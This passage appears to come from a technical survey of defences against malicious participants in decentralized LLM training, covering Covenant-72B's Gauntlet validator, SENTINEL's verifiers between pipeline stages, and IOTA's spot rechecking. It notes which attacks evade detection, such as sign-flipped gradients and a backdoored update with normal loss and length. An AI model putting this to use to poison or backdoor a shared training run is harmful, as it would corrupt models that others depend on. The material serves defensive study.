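Compression makes some robust rules harder to use. Each Covenant-72B participant sends only 1.6% of the entries in each block. Unless most participants choose the same entries, nearly every coordinate contains mostly zeros, so the coordinate-wise median is almost entirely zero and the model stops learning.

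Covenant-72B relies on Gauntlet, a system in which a validator chooses the contributors for each round:

1. The validator runs quick checks on every participant, for example that its copy of the model is up to date.
2. For a sample of participants, it measures the loss on a small batch of text before and after applying each update.
3. It compares the improvement on the participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data. A participant whose update helps more on the other data gets a negative score, because it may have copied someone else's work.
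4. It combines these results with a ranking from earlier rounds and selects the contributors.
5. The system rescales the selected updates relative to their median length, and every participant downloads and averages them.

The rescaling in step 5 is the part most clearly inherited from robust aggregation. It is a form of norm bounding with a limit based on the median. With 20 contributors, one false update can shift the average by only about a twentieth of the median length. The loss test resembles Zeno's, and the trusted sample it needs is easy to obtain here because the training data are public web text. The ranking over time lets the validator consider each participant's history, which rules such as Krum do not use.

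The final step is a plain average, so the defence depends heavily on the validator's selection. A dishonest validator could admit only its accomplices, so the run still needed a trusted party even though anyone could join without advance approval.

The run also depends on paying participants for useful updates through Bittensor, a blockchain network. Payment gives people a reason to contribute expensive hardware, but also to fake the work, which is why the run tests for copying. Payment does little to deter someone who values a damaged model more than the reward.

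An update containing a backdoor could pass every check if it also improved ordinary predictions and had a normal length. Lidin and colleagues evaluated model quality, training speed and participant turnover, but did not report tests with planted attackers. The run shows that a large group of strangers can train a useful model, but it gives much weaker evidence about security.

### When machines hold different layers

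Each Covenant-72B participant needed enough hardware for the whole model. Pipeline parallelism lowers this requirement by giving each machine only some of the layers. One machine runs a batch through its layers and passes the results, called activations, to a machine that holds the next layers. The second machine then sends back the gradients with respect to those activations.

Krum and the median do not fit these messages. Machines in different stages compute different functions, so their outputs are not estimates of the same vector. Machines in the same stage hold the same layers but process different texts. The next stage needs the activations for each text separately, and replacing those activations with their median would mix up the texts.

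*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) instead places trusted verifiers between the stages. A verifier keeps a running average of the activations and gradients that pass through it, and flags any that are unusually far from that average. It replaces flagged gradients with the running average so training can continue, and bans machines whose messages are repeatedly flagged.

SENTINEL was tested on a model with 600 million parameters, trained on 128 machines, a quarter of them malicious. When the malicious machines sent zeros as activations, the final loss was 11.76 without SENTINEL and 3.81 with it, compared with 3.82 in normal training. SENTINEL's running average was essential. When attackers sent old activations, comparing each message only with the current average gave a loss of 6.25, compared with 3.83 for SENTINEL.

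SENTINEL never caught machines that reversed the sign of every gradient entry or randomly flipped 1% of the signs. The losses were 3.89 and 3.99. Both attacks did much less harm than sending zeros, which partly supports Dolatabadi and colleagues' argument that undetected attacks have little effect. But a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means about 18% higher perplexity, which is not negligible.

SENTINEL also needs a training period with only honest machines, honest control of the first and last layers, and an honest majority in every stage. In the experiments, Dolatabadi and colleagues spread the attackers evenly among the stages. If 32 malicious machines were instead assigned at random among 16 stages of eight machines each, the chance that at least one stage lacked an honest majority would be above 80%. Their theorem about random assignment gives no useful guarantee for stages this small.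 With 100 machines in each of 16 stages, it guarantees an honest majority in every stage with 99% confidence if no more than about 31% of the machines are malicious.

Recomputing the messages is more reliable but takes more work. In a comparison by Dolatabadi and colleagues, an earlier method that duplicated every machine's work caught all the attackers but halved the training speed. In *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) proposed a system in which validators rerun the work of randomly chosen machines without warning them. The validators accept results that are similar enough, without requiring an exact match, and pay each machine by the number of batches it processes.

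Robust aggregation can still be used in pipeline training. After processing their batches, machines with the same layers average their parameter gradients, which are again comparable vectors. Dolatabadi and colleagues replaced that average with Krum or Bulyan while SENTINEL checked the messages between stages. With three of every eight machines malicious, the final loss was 3.87 with Krum and 3.88 with Bulyan, compared with 3.83 with ordinary averaging. The attackers in this test corrupted only the messages between stages, so the robust rules had no false parameter gradients to remove and slightly increased the loss.
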